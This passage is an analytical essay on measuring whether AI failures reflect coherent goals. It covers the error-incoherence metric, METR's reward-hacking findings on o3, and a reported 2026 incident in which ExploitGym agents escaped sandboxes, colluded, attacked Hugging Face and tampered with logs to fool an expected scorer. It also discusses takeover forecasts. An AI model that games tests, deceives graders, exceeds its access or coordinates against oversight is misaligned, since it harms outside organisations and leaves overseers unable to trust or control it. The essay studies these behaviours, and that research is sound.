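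Some patches are also much narrower than others. When Wang and colleagues protected tools with checks such as lists of forbidden actions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 7 of 144 sessions. After they altered the scenarios to get around the checks, it caused harm in 22 of 69. In another test, a tool changed after the user had approved it. Approval based on the tool's name allowed harm in 15 of 16 sessions, but approval based on a digital fingerprint of its description prevented harm in all 16. The researchers designed the ways around the checks, so these results don't show how often agents would find them unaided.

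A supporter of the engineering view can reply that safeguards may work even if the tendency remains. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that its models' propensity to compromise outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in its products. The result comes from the company's own tests, but it suggests that the conditions an agent runs in can greatly affect its behavior.

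The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, mainly because they provide extra time. It doubts that they will work against much more capable systems, and compares the problem to that of an intelligence agency, which needs secure computers but also has to know whether its employees are enemy spies. Accidents are easier to guard against. A backup in a separate account will usually survive a mistaken command, but an agent that keeps searching for a way around its restrictions may eventually find the account's password.

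## What the incoherence measure says about goal pursuit

Error-incoherence depends only on how results vary between attempts. If one agent deleted a backup by mistake in three attempts out of ten, and another hunted down the password to the backup and deleted it equally often, the damage would be the same and so would their error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues nevertheless take their results as evidence that future systems are less likely to pursue unintended goals consistently. Some critics accept that errors become less consistent on long tasks but dispute that conclusion.

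### Purposeful failures that look random

Simple arithmetic with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose a coding agent either repairs the software, which counts as 0, or games the tests, which counts as 1. The correct result is 0. If the agent games the tests with probability $p$, its average result is $p$, so the squared bias is $p^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. The total error is $p$, and

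$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{p(1-p)}{p} = 1-p.$$

An agent that cheats in 30 percent of its attempts at every task has an error-incoherence of 0.7. If it instead always cheats on the same 30 percent of tasks and never on the rest, its error-incoherence is 0, because its results don't change between attempts at the same task.

| Invented agent | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
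|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cheats on 30% of tasks, never on the rest | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Cheats in 60% of attempts at every task | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Cheats in 30% of attempts at every task | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Cheats in 10% of attempts at every task | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Cheats in 0.1% of attempts at every task | 0.000001 | 0.000999 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Every cheating attempt in the table may be equally purposeful, with all its steps serving one end. The agent might search for the file with the expected answers, find it locked, work out another way to read it and disguise the copied answers as a calculation. On its other attempts, the same agent may never come across the file.

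If the probability of cheating differs between tasks, with an average of $\bar p$ and a variance of $s^2$, the formula becomes

$$\text{error-incoherence} = 1 - \bar p - \frac{s^2}{\bar p}.$$

Error-incoherence falls when the agent cheats more often or concentrates its cheating in particular tasks. Neither has much to do with how purposeful the cheating is. If a developer reduced cheating from 60 to 10 percent of attempts at every task, error-incoherence would rise from 0.4 to 0.9, although the agent might exploit the remaining loopholes just as methodically.

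### A new name for the measure

One commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* compared the study to a mistake described in a 1976 essay, *Artificial Intelligence meets Natural Stupidity*, in which researchers build something mathematical, name it after a human trait and then announce discoveries about the trait. A reply on behalf of Hägele and colleagues accepted that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. It distinguished this from two properties the study had not measured: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt are consistent with each other. Measuring the second would be more useful for recognizing an agent that cheats methodically in three attempts out of ten.

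The reply also conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially of superintelligent systems. Hägele and colleagues then revised both the paper and their blog post about it. In the abstract, they changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" in the claim that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate it. In the blog post, they now call the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence". They also replaced a closing point about the dangers of unpredictable AI with one about the limits of their method. The method needs well-defined targets, which limits what they can confidently measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

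Sohl-Dickstein later apologized for the blog post, which he said the team had put together much more hastily than the paper, but he did not withdraw the argument about goals. The revised post by Hägele and colleagues still says, as does the paper's abstract, that the results make research on reward hacking and misspecified goals relatively more important. The new name makes the measurements harder to misread, but drawing conclusions about goals from them still requires a separate argument.

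### A large share of a small error

RobertM, who wrote the critique, imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is almost 1, but he thinks it could still coherently pursue goals contrary to his interests. If his bias figure is already squared, these values nearly match the last row of the table, which describes an agent that cheats once in a thousand attempts. Any system that fails only rarely on each task will have an error-incoherence close to 1, whatever it does when it fails.

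Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position. He argued that if such a model pursued a goal it was not trained to pursue, the goal would not be consistent across copies or over time. He made an exception for models trained directly toward a harmful goal.

A high error-incoherence ratio does not establish that a model's rare failures serve different goals. Suppose a model answers a four-option question wrongly in 30 percent of attempts, and researchers measure error by squared differences between probabilities. Error-incoherence is 0.7 if the model always picks the same wrong option and 0.8 if it spreads its mistakes evenly over all three wrong options. If it errs only once in a thousand attempts, the values are 0.9990 and 0.9993, so the measure is nearly the same for a repeated wrong choice as for random mistakes. A system with that failure rate would fail about a thousand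 times in a million jobs, and all of those failures could serve the same goal.

### Mistakes that have nothing to do with goals

A model can also be consistently wrong because it lacks the skill to be right. RobertM objects that Hägele and colleagues treat bias from a lack of ability as if it came from a tendency to aim at the wrong thing. In the bowl experiment, small networks learned to imitate an optimizer. The smallest ones stalled before reaching the target, and their remaining distance from it counted as bias, although they weren't heading anywhere else. RobertM therefore thinks the experiment provides almost no evidence about superintelligent systems.

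Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction confusing, since a lack of ability can cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. He also defended the extrapolation, arguing that trends in a model's error often continue from toy systems to capable ones, and said he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. That is a good reason to expect the measured trend to continue, but it doesn't show that a trend in skill is also a trend in aims.

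David Johnston, who defended parts of the study in the same discussion, made the more cautious claim that the faster fall in bias was evidence that models learn the right target before they become good at reaching it. He considered the strength of this evidence an open question.

Ordinary mistakes may also explain why error-incoherence rises on harder tasks. Sohaib Imran calls the result "trivially obvious" because people and models make more mistakes on complex tasks, but there is no reason for consistently misaligned actions to increase, so mistakes must account for a larger share of the errors. His argument assumes that mistakes are inconsistent, but many are consistent. A model that has learned the wrong formula will give the same wrong answer every time, and in the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, agents usually repeated their accidents. The result was therefore not inevitable,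 even if difficulty explains much of it.

The rise in incoherence with longer reasoning may come partly from the questions, if long arguments can make more of the answers look plausible whatever the model's aims. But if this were the whole explanation, larger reasoning budgets should also have made errors less consistent, and they generally made them more consistent. The correlation holds either way, so developers can still expect varied errors when a model reasons for a long time, even if the cause has nothing to do with how it pursues goals.

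Model size should be a better guide, since the dispute is about what happens as systems become more capable, but the results are mixed. RobertM originally claimed that consistency increased with size in almost every experiment, but he softened this claim after Johnston pointed out exceptions. Sonnet 4, for example, had more consistent errors than the OpenAI models on some tasks and less consistent errors on others. RobertM still considers most of the upward trends in error-incoherence to be noise. For the Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five question groups and rose slightly in the hardest group.

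Sohl-Dickstein counted differently and found a clear positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence in two of three settings, the bowl experiment with tiny networks and his survey of opinions. Results were mixed in the third setting, which should count for more than the other two because it tested language models of different sizes.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Sohl-Dickstein himself concludes that greater intelligence does not reliably make errors more consistent on fixed tasks. He expects errors to become less consistent mainly because smarter models will do more complex work. That would depend on the work remaining hard for them, since larger models' errors on easy questions became more consistent.

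### Why a competent system might fail consistently

Johnston also argued for a connection between variance and goals, starting from a claim associated with Yudkowsky that capabilities generalize further than alignment. On this view, training eventually produces a system that is very good at achieving many different things, but only loosely determines what the system tries to achieve. If such a system had the wrong goal, it would normally pursue that goal in the best way available, so it should fail the same way each time, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin.

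A system might instead choose a goal at random on each occasion and pursue it competently. Johnston thinks this would be unstable because the system would need to keep a lot of information about its current goal. If it forgot what it was doing yesterday, it might choose another goal today. It would end up acting ineffectively despite being capable of much better.

If capabilities do not generalize further than alignment, a capable system in an unfamiliar situation would be more likely to make a mistake than to pursue the wrong goal competently. Its errors could be random or depend on unimportant details. Johnston concludes that high variance with low bias is some evidence against the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but he does not claim to know how much. In a later comment, he suggests that a well-calibrated description of the study would be "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable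 AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

The strength of this evidence depends on the task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous wrong goal, and that inconsistent failures are four times as likely if it has no such goal. Observing them changes the odds of a wrong goal from 1 to 9 to

$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{36},$$

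which is a probability of about 2.7 percent. But a model that wants to collect passwords has no obvious reason to choose a wrong answer in a chemistry exam. If inconsistent exam mistakes are equally likely whether or not the model has the wrong goal, the probability stays at 10 percent. Johnston's argument is therefore plausible for tasks where the wrong goal would change the result, but most of the study's tasks were not designed to bring out such a difference.

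A deceptive system creates a similar problem. RobertM argues that schemers could "look 'incoherent' but friendly while you're measuring them". Such a system would do its best on the tests to earn people's trust, so researchers would measure only its honest mistakes. Sohl-Dickstein replies that deception belongs with bias, because a schemer would consistently cause an outcome its developers did not want. Both descriptions can fit the same system. Its lifetime behavior might show a large bias, but researchers can calculate bias only from the tasks they run. If the system does not act on its hidden goal during those tasks, the goal adds nothing to the measured bias or variance.

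Competent systems may also have good reasons to vary their behavior. One commenter notes that the best strategy in a game is often random. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who chooses at random wins half the games on average, whatever the opponent does. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the target is to win, this player's squared bias and variance are both 0.25, so the error-incoherence is 0.5. A player who always shows heads does worse against an opponent who notices, losing every game, but has an error-incoherence of 0.

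The objection is weak for exam questions with one right answer but matters when an opponent is watching. An agent that wanted to sabotage its work and expected occasional inspections might sabotage a random one in twenty attempts. By the earlier formula, its error-incoherence would be 0.95. Johnston's argument excludes such cases, where acting at random is at least as good as a fixed choice. But these include some of the cases where developers would most need to recognize a hidden goal.

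### Measuring what a flawed objective does

Sohl-Dickstein argues that a model with zero error in training would optimize perfectly and be perfectly aligned with its training goal. That would still leave $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$, the error from a badly chosen training goal. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had no meaningful misspecification, so their experiments did not measure this error. On SWE-bench, for example, any solution that passed the unit tests without fixing the bug would have counted as perfect. They reach their conclusion about reward hacking partly by elimination. If capable systems seldom pursue untrained goals consistently, badly chosen training goals account for more of the remaining danger. That argument may be right, but it does not establish how large the danger is or how it changes with capability.

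To measure the missing term, researchers would need two scores for each task, one for the proxy objective and one for the intended goal. They could leave a deliberate loophole, such as a test file that the agent can edit, and use separate hidden tests to check whether the software works. Because they had planted the loophole, they would know what fully exploiting it looks like. Let $y$ be the intended result, $z$ the result of exploiting the loophole every time, and $\bar f$ the model's average result. Then

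$$\bar f - y = \underbrace{(\bar f - z)}_{\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}} + \underbrace{(z-y)}_{\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}}.$$

Researchers would have to train models on the flawed score, since $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$ concerns the training objective. If the loophole appeared only in the final test, the results would instead show how behavior learned in earlier training carries over. Researchers would also need a control version of every task with the loophole closed, to measure how often each model fails through ordinary mistakes.

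Thirty attempts per task, the minimum in the original study, might not be enough to catch rare cheating. If a model cheats in 1 percent of attempts, the chance of seeing no cheating in 30 is $0.99^{30}$, or about 74 percent. The researchers would also have to read the failed attempts to check whether the steps in each worked toward the same goal. Otherwise they could not distinguish occasional but purposeful cheating from confusion.

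Repeating this with increasingly capable models could test Hägele and colleagues' expectation that $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$ will come to dominate. Count honest work as 0 and cheating as 1, so that $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}} = 1$. Suppose a weaker model exploits the loophole in 20 percent of attempts at every task and a stronger one in 90 percent, and neither makes any other errors. Then $\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}$ shrinks from −0.8 to −0.1, because the stronger model more faithfully does what training rewards. The total error rises from 0.2 to 0.9, while error-incoherence falls from 0.8 to 0.1. If the expectation is right, errors on tasks like these should become more consistent as models improve, even if errors on hard exam questions do not.

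Other results would count against that expectation. Stronger models might notice the loophole and not exploit it, which would lower both their error and their bias. Or they might keep cheating in about 30 percent of attempts at every task while getting better at it, which would keep error-incoherence high.

Software is a practical place to start because hidden tests can check the intended goal reasonably well. Hägele and colleagues avoided AI judges to keep their measures well defined and unbiased, and this experiment would need an equally reliable second score. Such a score is much harder to find for a research report, where a mistaken judge could reward the same misleading work as the original grader did.

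## How consistently models exploit flawed tests

Real tests often contain loopholes that nobody planted, and evaluators have recorded how models behave when they find one. A model that pursues a high score should exploit the same loophole repeatedly, ignore reminders of what the user wants, and look for another method when the first one fails, whereas a model that cheats by mistake should do so unpredictably and usually stop when reminded. Repetition alone can't distinguish the two, because agents in the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt also repeated their accidents. It also matters whether the model knew that the user did not want the shortcut.

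### Rates that vary from task to task

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's o3 on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated. It also interfered with the timer so that the program seemed to take almost no time.

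METR found such cheating in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on HCAST and over 30 percent of its runs on RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. These figures come from an early version of the model, but METR saw similar results with the version OpenAI released.

The average hides how consistent the cheating was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model cheats in 100, 40, 10, 0 and 0 percent of its attempts at five tasks. The average rate is 30 percent. Counting cheating as 1 and honest work as 0, the average variance within a task is

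$$\frac{0 + 0.24 + 0.09 + 0 + 0}{5} = 0.066,$$

so the error-incoherence is $0.066/0.30 = 0.22$. If the model instead cheated in 30 percent of attempts at every task, it would be 0.70. METR found high-scoring hacks in three families of RE-Bench tasks, one of which included the task where o3 always cheated or stood beside it, so the real pattern is probably closer to the first case than the second.

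METR suggests several reasons why o3 cheated more often on RE-Bench than on HCAST. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the entire scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may also have led the model to consider bypassing it. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software. If the visible scoring function is the main reason, o3's low rate of cheating on HCAST may reflect fewer chances to cheat rather than greater honesty.

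The counts are also minimums. On RE-Bench, METR first looked for suspiciously high scores, then read every run in the three families where it had found cheating. Reading the runs turned up many more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed. HCAST scores cannot exceed 1, so METR could not use unusually high scores to find cheating there. Instead, it had another AI model flag suspicious runs for people to check.

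METR compared the two methods on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The search for high scores found three cheating runs and the AI monitor found four, with only two runs in common. If the methods miss cases independently, a standard estimate of the total is $3 \times 4 / 2 = 6$, one more than the five they found together. This estimate is rough and leaves out any kind of cheating that neither method can recognize.

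Some cases were hard to classify. In a programming-contest task, o3 often assumed that the answers were somewhere on the computer and wrote code to read them, but no answers were there. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a habit from training. In another task, models used operations that the instructions had forbidden and often scored very well. METR left that task out because the models might have forgotten the rule.

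*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, an account of a one-week course project, mentions ten runs, seven of which looked like genuine attempts. With so few runs, the true share of genuine attempts could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent.

### Telling a model not to cheat

The boat that circled for points did not know what a race was, so it could not have known it was cheating. METR argues that this explanation no longer works for language models, which can describe what their designers want. After o3 produced its plan for the graphics-chip task, METR asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" in 10 out of 10 attempts. But on some other tasks it reliably said that its shortcut was what the user wanted, so it did not always know it was cheating.

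METR then tested whether clearer instructions would help. It added one of four messages to the prompt for a single RE-Bench task, ran o3 20 times with each, and counted how often the model's first response described a plan to cheat. Three of the messages asked o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. These made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

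A result of 14 out of 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of roughly 48 to 85 percent. METR also considers the research scenario contrived enough that o3 might have recognized it as a test. OpenAI's filters sometimes rejected a prompt, and METR had to run it again. If the cheating itself triggered the filters, the published rates are too low.

Despite these limits, the experiment's results are hard to explain as a series of mistakes. Someone who has misunderstood an assignment will normally correct their approach once it is explained. METR also paid people to do its tasks, with more money for better scores. It knows of only one who cheated the way the models did, though people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

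The experiment doesn't show whether o3 was aiming for a high score or following a habit. METR points out that its tests gave the model no reward, so o3 must have learned this behavior earlier. It might have learned to pursue high scores, or it might have learned to look for a workaround whenever it sees a scoring function. That habit could persist despite an instruction not to cheat, even if o3 wasn't pursuing any goal.

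### Changing what a model believes about its grader

One way to distinguish a fixed habit from an attempt to win the grader's approval is to change what the model expects the grader to approve. A fixed habit should persist, but a model seeking approval should change its behavior.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research tested whether models pursue the grader's approval or the user's goals. Ordinary tests cannot distinguish the two when the grader rewards helpful work, because both lead to the same behavior. The researchers therefore trained models further on synthetic documents describing graders whose preferences conflicted with what users or developers wanted, then measured how often the models did what each party preferred.

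In its simplest form, the comparison needs two copies of a model that differ only in what they believe about the grader:

$$\Delta = P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{grader rewards it}) - P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{grader penalizes it}).$$

Suppose a coding agent takes a shortcut in 60 percent of runs when it believes the grader rewards shortcuts, and in 15 percent when it believes the grader penalizes them. Then $\Delta = 0.60 - 0.15 = 0.45$. If a careless agent or one with a fixed habit took the shortcut in 30 percent of runs under either belief, its $\Delta$ would be 0, although it might cheat as often as the first agent on an ordinary test.

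Højmark and colleagues applied their method to partly trained versions of o3 from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run without safety training. On coding and alignment tasks, these versions often sided with the grader against users or developers. This is better evidence that different shortcuts serve a common aim than a high rate of cheating would be, because the researchers changed the models' belief and then saw their behavior change.

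This result still doesn't show how the finished models behave, because developers normally add safety training before release. The researchers also measured sensitivity to the grader's preferences in the situations they tested. A model could be very sensitive to those preferences without having any plan that extends beyond the task.

### Cheating on the longest tasks

Most of the o3 results are from 2025, and METR has since looked at newer models doing longer work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) reports that in some apparently successful runs on tasks that take people hours, the agent had hacked the evaluation or cheated in another way. Secure AI Now's newsletter summary, *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, puts the share at 16 percent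 of successful runs on the hardest tasks.

The 16 percent is a share of the runs that appeared to succeed, not of all runs. Suppose that 50 of 100 runs appear to succeed and agents cheated in 8 of those 50. The share is $8/50$, or 16 percent. If agents also tried to cheat in 20 of the failed runs, they attempted it in 28 percent of all runs, but a figure calculated this way would still be 16 percent.

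METR also documented 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their assignments, deceived people or both. In one, an agent faked a screenshot of a web application to show that it had finished the job. In another, an agent accidentally saw the correct answer to a question, then widened the margin of error on its own estimate so the result would not look "implausibly tight". Confusion does not explain the second case very well, since the agent had to anticipate what a reviewer would find suspicious. But METR gathered the incidents from public documents, private reports by companies and its own tests, so they show what agents can do but not how often they do it.

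Cheating has become common enough to affect estimates of what models can do. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 percent time horizon at 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The higher estimate is far beyond the range that METR considers reliable.

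Suppose that on tasks of a certain length, a model succeeds honestly in 35 percent of runs, cheats in 30 percent and fails in 35 percent. Its success rate is 35 percent if cheating counts as failure and 65 percent if it counts as success. If the evaluator discards the cheating runs, the rate is $35/70$, or 50 percent. The model's 50 percent horizon would therefore be shorter than the length of these tasks under the first rule, longer under the second and equal to it under the third.

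The size of the gap doesn't show how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, because METR has few tasks that take people longer than a working day, and a modest number of runs on them can change the estimate a lot. The gap does suggest that the cheating wasn't limited to a few runs on easy tasks, where counting it either way would hardly change the estimate.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack in July 2026 grew out of a cybersecurity test named ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a vulnerability, which the agent has to use to obtain a piece of data called the flag. Agents were told that they would fail if they got the flag any other way. But some tasks were broken, because nobody could reach the flag through the intended vulnerability. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

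METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. Two METR employees and Greenblatt, who was working for Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate without permission and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

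Broken tasks seem to have started it. According to OpenAI, 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved. Agents were therefore roughly 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one of the other 700.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the vulnerability. They could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their records for how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but hundreds of agents tried for several days to deceive the scorer they expected.

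METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. It had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned the scorer and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. Around 60 percent mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and around 30 percent mainly wanted to find solutions or earlier records. Many had only a vague hope of finding something useful. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions.

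During this work, agents escaped their isolated environments, gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems and tampered with some records of their own actions.

The agents' work was surprisingly well organized. One agent took over the notes of another that was running out of time, divided the problem into several projects and assigned hundreds of jobs. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but could give the rest useful information. At times, though, agents overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to wait.

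Many agents recognized that Hugging Face was outside their assignment. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found one that refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Another continued but avoided changes that might disrupt Hugging Face's servers. When an agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to data, a second agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first complied. METR searched the records and found three to six agents that considered alerting people, but none that tried.

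Training had rewarded similar shortcuts. In one task, OpenAI asked an agent to publish a post with a particular update time, but the software didn't let it set the time. The agent took control of more of the computer than its task allowed, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that cheating and this kind of probing both increased during training runs that contributed to the research model mainly responsible for the attack. Most of the cheating was much milder, such as looking up answers on public websites.

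### A common objective or an unusual accident

OpenAI attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, a model trained to be very persistent, and messages that drew other agents away from their assignments. The low overall rate of attacks fits this account. The exact number of agents is secret, but if OpenAI launched 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5 percent of them. Error-incoherence would then be 0.965 by the formula for an agent that cheats equally often at every task.

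That number combines the chance that an agent found the message board with the very different chance that it then joined the attack. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90 percent of them joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. Agents on the board therefore behaved very consistently, and most of the variation seems to come from whether an agent had a reason and an opportunity to find it.

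Those agents did not decide independently, however. They read each other's messages, and some received direct assignments. If the decisions of $n$ agents have a correlation of $\rho$, they contain about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent decisions. For 1,200 agents and an invented correlation of 0.1, this comes to about ten. The attack is therefore much weaker evidence of what a single agent would do than the number of participants suggests. It also shows a danger that separate attempts cannot reveal. Independent mistakes tend to cancel out when many agents work on a problem, but here one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did.

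Other evidence does not depend on agents influencing each other. The agent that started the main message board did not know that others had set one up about five hours earlier. The notes that agents left in May also originated in tasks they could not complete because they could not reach the files they needed. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to improvise unauthorized message boards since then, and METR notes that agents from other companies have done so too. The attack may be an outlier, but the behavior that led to it recurred under similar conditions.

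The agents' shared aim looks more like a proxy objective than an independent goal. They pursued a passing score, and they held back correct flags because of a false belief about how the scorer worked. Højmark and colleagues measured this kind of sensitivity to a grader, although here nobody tested a comparison group with a different belief. The agents' efforts at concealment also fit a proxy objective, since both investigations found that agents focused heavily on fooling automated scorers and rarely seemed concerned about hiding from people.

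The agents' willingness to sacrifice their own attempts is harder to explain. Some believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag, so they had little to lose. Others shared discoveries that could not improve their own scores, and described this as helping their peers. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it suspects this training carried over to the unofficial board. If so, many of the agents were combining two trained habits, getting a good score and helping other agents, in ways nobody had wanted.

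Cotra, one of the two METR investigators, drew a more alarming conclusion in a personal essay. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The agents had worked together on a much larger scale, pursued a more ambitious aim and tried harder to deceive. She thinks agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company within another six months, and that the operation could then gradually take control of the company's research. She accepts that the agents in July were not trying to do this, but thinks they could easily have deceived people instead of the scorer if that had been their focus.

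Her forecast depends on the agents' aims growing as quickly as their abilities. The attack is good evidence about their abilities, because they discovered new vulnerabilities and kept a complicated project going for days, but it is weaker evidence about their aims, because everything they did served tests that would soon end. One reader of the essay suggested that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description for a system that was trying very hard to complete its task and found it useful to communicate and hide information. If that reader is right, developers should look for different things, though a future attack would be no less harmful.

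The strongest point in OpenAI's favor is that its production setup could reduce the propensity for such attacks a hundredfold. The company credits this to ChatGPT's instructions and software in one passage of its report and to those of Codex, its coding product, in another. A model steadily pursuing the score should be harder to redirect, and o3 had hardly responded to METR's instructions a year before. However, the production setup includes much more than one added sentence, and the published account does not show which part caused the drop.

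The independent evidence also has gaps. OpenAI supplied the records and selected most of them by searching for agents that had used the message board, so they contain little about agents that simply gave up on a broken task. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. They found no case of it lying to them, but it made mistakes and sometimes adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing.

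### More reasoning and more consistent cheating

OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to use the message board and join the attack as their tasks became harder and they used more reasoning. This appears to conflict with Hägele and colleagues' finding that errors become less consistent when models reason for longer. Both results may be right, because models can go wrong in different ways on an exam question than on a broken hacking task.

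Suppose an agent has a probability $h$ of finding a shortcut at each step, and takes it with probability $r$ once it has found one. After $n$ steps, the probability that it has cheated is

$$p = r\left(1-(1-h)^n\right).$$

If $h$ is 0.5 percent and $r$ is 90 percent, the agent cheats in about 35 percent of 100-step runs and about 89 percent of 1,000-step runs. If cheating is its only error, its error-incoherence falls from about 0.65 in the shorter runs to 0.11 in the longer ones. Exam questions usually have no such shortcut, so a model that reasons for longer may only find more ways to reach a wrong answer.

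The finding by Hägele and colleagues concerns models that happened to reason for longer, whereas giving models larger reasoning budgets generally had the opposite effect. OpenAI also set how much its agents could reason, so its result is closer to the budget comparison, and the effect is in the same direction.

Reasoning may still have only a small effect on cheating in other settings. Other tests have found that models exploit flawed specifications only slightly more often when given a larger reasoning budget. ExploitGym combined broken tasks with budgets far beyond those in OpenAI's products. Its agents could also share what they found, so an agent that used little reasoning could join an attack that others had spent days preparing.

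Researchers could separate these influences by giving isolated agents both the broken task and a repaired version many times at each level of reasoning. If cheating rose with reasoning only on the broken task, the main cause would be the lack of an honest way to succeed. If it rose on both, longer reasoning would be leading agents to cheat even when they could succeed honestly.

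## Whether stronger optimization makes a flawed objective worse

A model can search harder for a high score by reasoning for longer, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Developers can also intensify the search by training the model for longer, using a larger network, or generating many answers and keeping the one that scores best. Hägele and colleagues expect a flawed objective to account for a growing share of a model's errors as the model improves, which could happen even if the flaw did no more damage than before. A separate claim is that searching harder makes the flaw do more damage.

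People who argue that stronger optimization makes a flawed objective worse usually cite Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about the problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This could mean that the measure exaggerates a real improvement, or that pursuing it makes things worse.

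### How selection picks out errors

Suppose a company generates many repairs to its billing software and keeps the one that an automatic reviewer rates highest. Each rating $U$ is the true quality $V$ plus the reviewer's error $X$. The winning repair is probably better than average, but it is also probably one that the reviewer overrated, because a lucky error helps a repair to win. If $V$ and $X$ are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, the expected quality of a repair with rating $u$ is

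$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

With equal variances, a repair rated 3 has an expected quality of 1.5, and one rated 6 has an expected quality of 3. Searching harder doubles the overstatement, from 1.5 to 3, but the company still gets a better repair. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that if this were the only effect, true quality would never fall as the rating rose. For harder selection to do harm, the errors must have a different pattern, or a high rating must require sacrificing something else.

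### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which proxies are safe however an agent optimizes them. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns under the true reward function, and $J_2(\pi)$ what it earns under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

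$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy $\pi'$ to another policy $\pi$ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it is incomplete but unhackable, because switching to a set of rooms with a higher proxy score never leaves the owner worse off. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the latter.

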